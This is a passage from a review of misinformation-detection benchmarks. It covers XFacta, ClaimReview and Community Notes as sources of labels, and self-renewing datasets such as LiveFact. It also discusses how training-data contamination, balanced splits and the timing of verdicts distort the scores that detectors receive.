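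Date filters in search engines help exclude newer pages, but Lu and Setiawan cite research showing that some still appear. It is safer to save the pages available when a claim appears and let the model search only those.

On older datasets, search can lower scores, as it did for GPT-4 on LIAR. Thibault and colleagues found the same effect on Check-COVID, where the model's F1 fell from 85.4% to 78.8%. The model may already have had enough information about these claims, with search mostly adding confusing material.

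### XFacta's recent but balanced posts

*XFacta* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset for testing models on recent events. It contains 1,200 real and 1,200 fake X posts with images, dated January 2024 to April 2025, after GPT-4o's October 2023 cut-off. BBC journalists or Community Notes had flagged the fake posts, and the real ones come from CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC. Each post has one of seven topic labels, such as politics, science or sport, and each topic has equal numbers of real and fake posts. The researchers also chose real posts with images similar to those in the fake ones.

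On a development set of 240 posts, searching for a post's text raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.8% to 87.1%. All the improvement was on real posts:

| | Real posts correct | Fake posts correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| No evidence | 50.8% | 90.8% |
| Text search | 97.5% | 76.7% |

News organisations report the same events, so a search easily confirms their posts. A search can also confirm the text of a fake post that pairs a true story with an unrelated photograph. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is why accuracy on fake posts fell.

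XFacta fixes the topic problem better than most datasets, but its real posts still come from four large news organisations. Testing on it therefore doesn't show how a detector would treat an accurate eyewitness post that no newspaper has covered.

Its even split between fake and real posts also inflates precision. The researchers' best system caught 90.4% of the fake posts in the test set and wrongly flagged 12.8% of the real ones, for a precision of 88%. At the 1.7% prevalence found in the YouTube comments, the same error rates would give a precision of 11%.

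### Where new labels come from

Datasets of recent claims need a steady supply of verdicts. Many get them through ClaimReview, a standard format in which fact-checkers tag their articles so that other services can find them. AVeriTeC and the new dataset from He and colleagues both started with ClaimReview data. According to *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), ClaimReview was the main source of fact-checks for Google Search, Microsoft Bing and Facebook before 2025. That study's copy of the ClaimReview data has 236,954 claims, more than 75% of them rated false or misleading.

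In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme, which paid independent organisations to check posts on Facebook and Instagram, and use a system modelled on Community Notes instead. If fact-checkers publish less because of the lost income, every dataset that relies on ClaimReview will get fewer new labels, and those labels may cover a narrower range of claims.

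Community Notes can supply labels in large numbers. After filtering, Singh and colleagues had 11,545 posts with helpful notes written in 2025, from which they extracted 15,992 claims. For comparison, the AVeriTeC organisers annotated 1,000 claims from 2024. But the notes cannot fully replace professional verdicts. In the team's own check, labels derived from notes matched independent judgements of the facts for 90.3% of claims. Some disagreements arose because the language model had made a claim stronger or more specific than the original post, and others because the note addressed the context instead of the claim.

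The filters also remove notes about images and video, so a dataset of text claims misses much of the misinformation that uses other media. Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of online claims combine text with other media, and AI-generated visuals were common in the TikTok misinformation that Science Feedback examined.

Posts have also become harder to access. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Singh and colleagues could use only posts whose details they could still retrieve through X's interface. Their rewritten claims remain usable after the posts disappear, but lack the context a fact-checker might need to trace a claim.

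### Benchmarks that renew themselves

Several research groups now add new claims regularly or have made their datasets easy to regenerate:

| Benchmark | Source of claims | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| CommunityFact | Community Notes | Can be rerun on each new archive |
| VERITAS | 108 fact-checking organisations | Quarterly |
| LiveFact | News events, with claims written by a language model | Monthly |
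| InfoOps Bench | Live monitoring of information operations | Weekly |
| XFacta | X posts flagged by a detector, for people to check | Last updated in August 2025 |

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) renews its claims without anyone reviewing each one, which makes weekly updates possible but also lets errors in the monitoring into the test. XFacta's updates do involve reviewers, but they may be inclined to accept a wrong explanation that sounds confident. Its detector labelled 265 of 500 new posts as fake and generated explanations to help them. He and colleagues describe XFacta as no longer actively maintained, so even a dataset designed for renewal can soon stop being updated.

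Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFact*, deal most directly with missing evidence. For 737 news events in November 2025, they had the language model o4-mini write 4,392 claims, which people then checked. A system sees only the evidence available three days before the event, on the day, or three days after. The correct answer changes with the evidence:

| Evidence available | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
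|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| On the day | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

With only the earliest evidence, GPT-5.2 was right 80.7% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B was right only 23.7% of the time because it kept giving definite verdicts. Always answering "ambiguous" would score 84.2%, so accuracy is a poor measure here. The same strategy would get a macro-F1 of about 30, so GPT-5.2's 64 is more impressive.

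LiveFact is a good test of whether a model withholds a verdict when it lacks the evidence to decide. However, a language model wrote LiveFact's claims from news reports, with roughly equal numbers of each label, whereas real misinformation work deals with rumours that people spread. All but 16 of the 2,919 claims written as real or fake could be settled within three days of the event, while many rumours that people spread take far longer.

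### Freshness, comparability and delay

A renewed benchmark protects against memorisation, but its scores are hard to compare over time. If one model scores 72 in November and a newer one scores 75 in December, the newer model may have scored higher only because the December claims were easier. The older model might score 76 on the December claims, which would make it the better of the two. Researchers therefore need to run both models on the same release. A fixed dataset makes this easy for years, but newer models are more likely to have seen it in training.

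Renewing a benchmark quickly also favours claims that are easy to settle. Suppose fact-checkers settle 600 of 1,000 new claims within a week and another 250 within three months, and leave 150 unresolved. If a detector correctly classifies 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, its accuracy will be 90% on a benchmark built after one week and 84% on one built after three months. Neither figure includes the unresolved claims.

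Singh and colleagues leave about three months between the last notes they use and the date of the archive, so that ratings can settle. This makes the labels more reliable, but some verdicts change much later. Lu and Setiawan recount that in April 2020 Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, and in May 2021 it allowed them again.

Researchers can keep later evidence and verdicts learned in training from influencing a test by running a detector on claims as they appear, saving its answers and the pages it read, and scoring it once there are verdicts. Claims that nobody has settled can stay in the dataset as "unknown". The saved pages would let researchers test newer models on the same evidence, although those models might have learned the outcomes in training.
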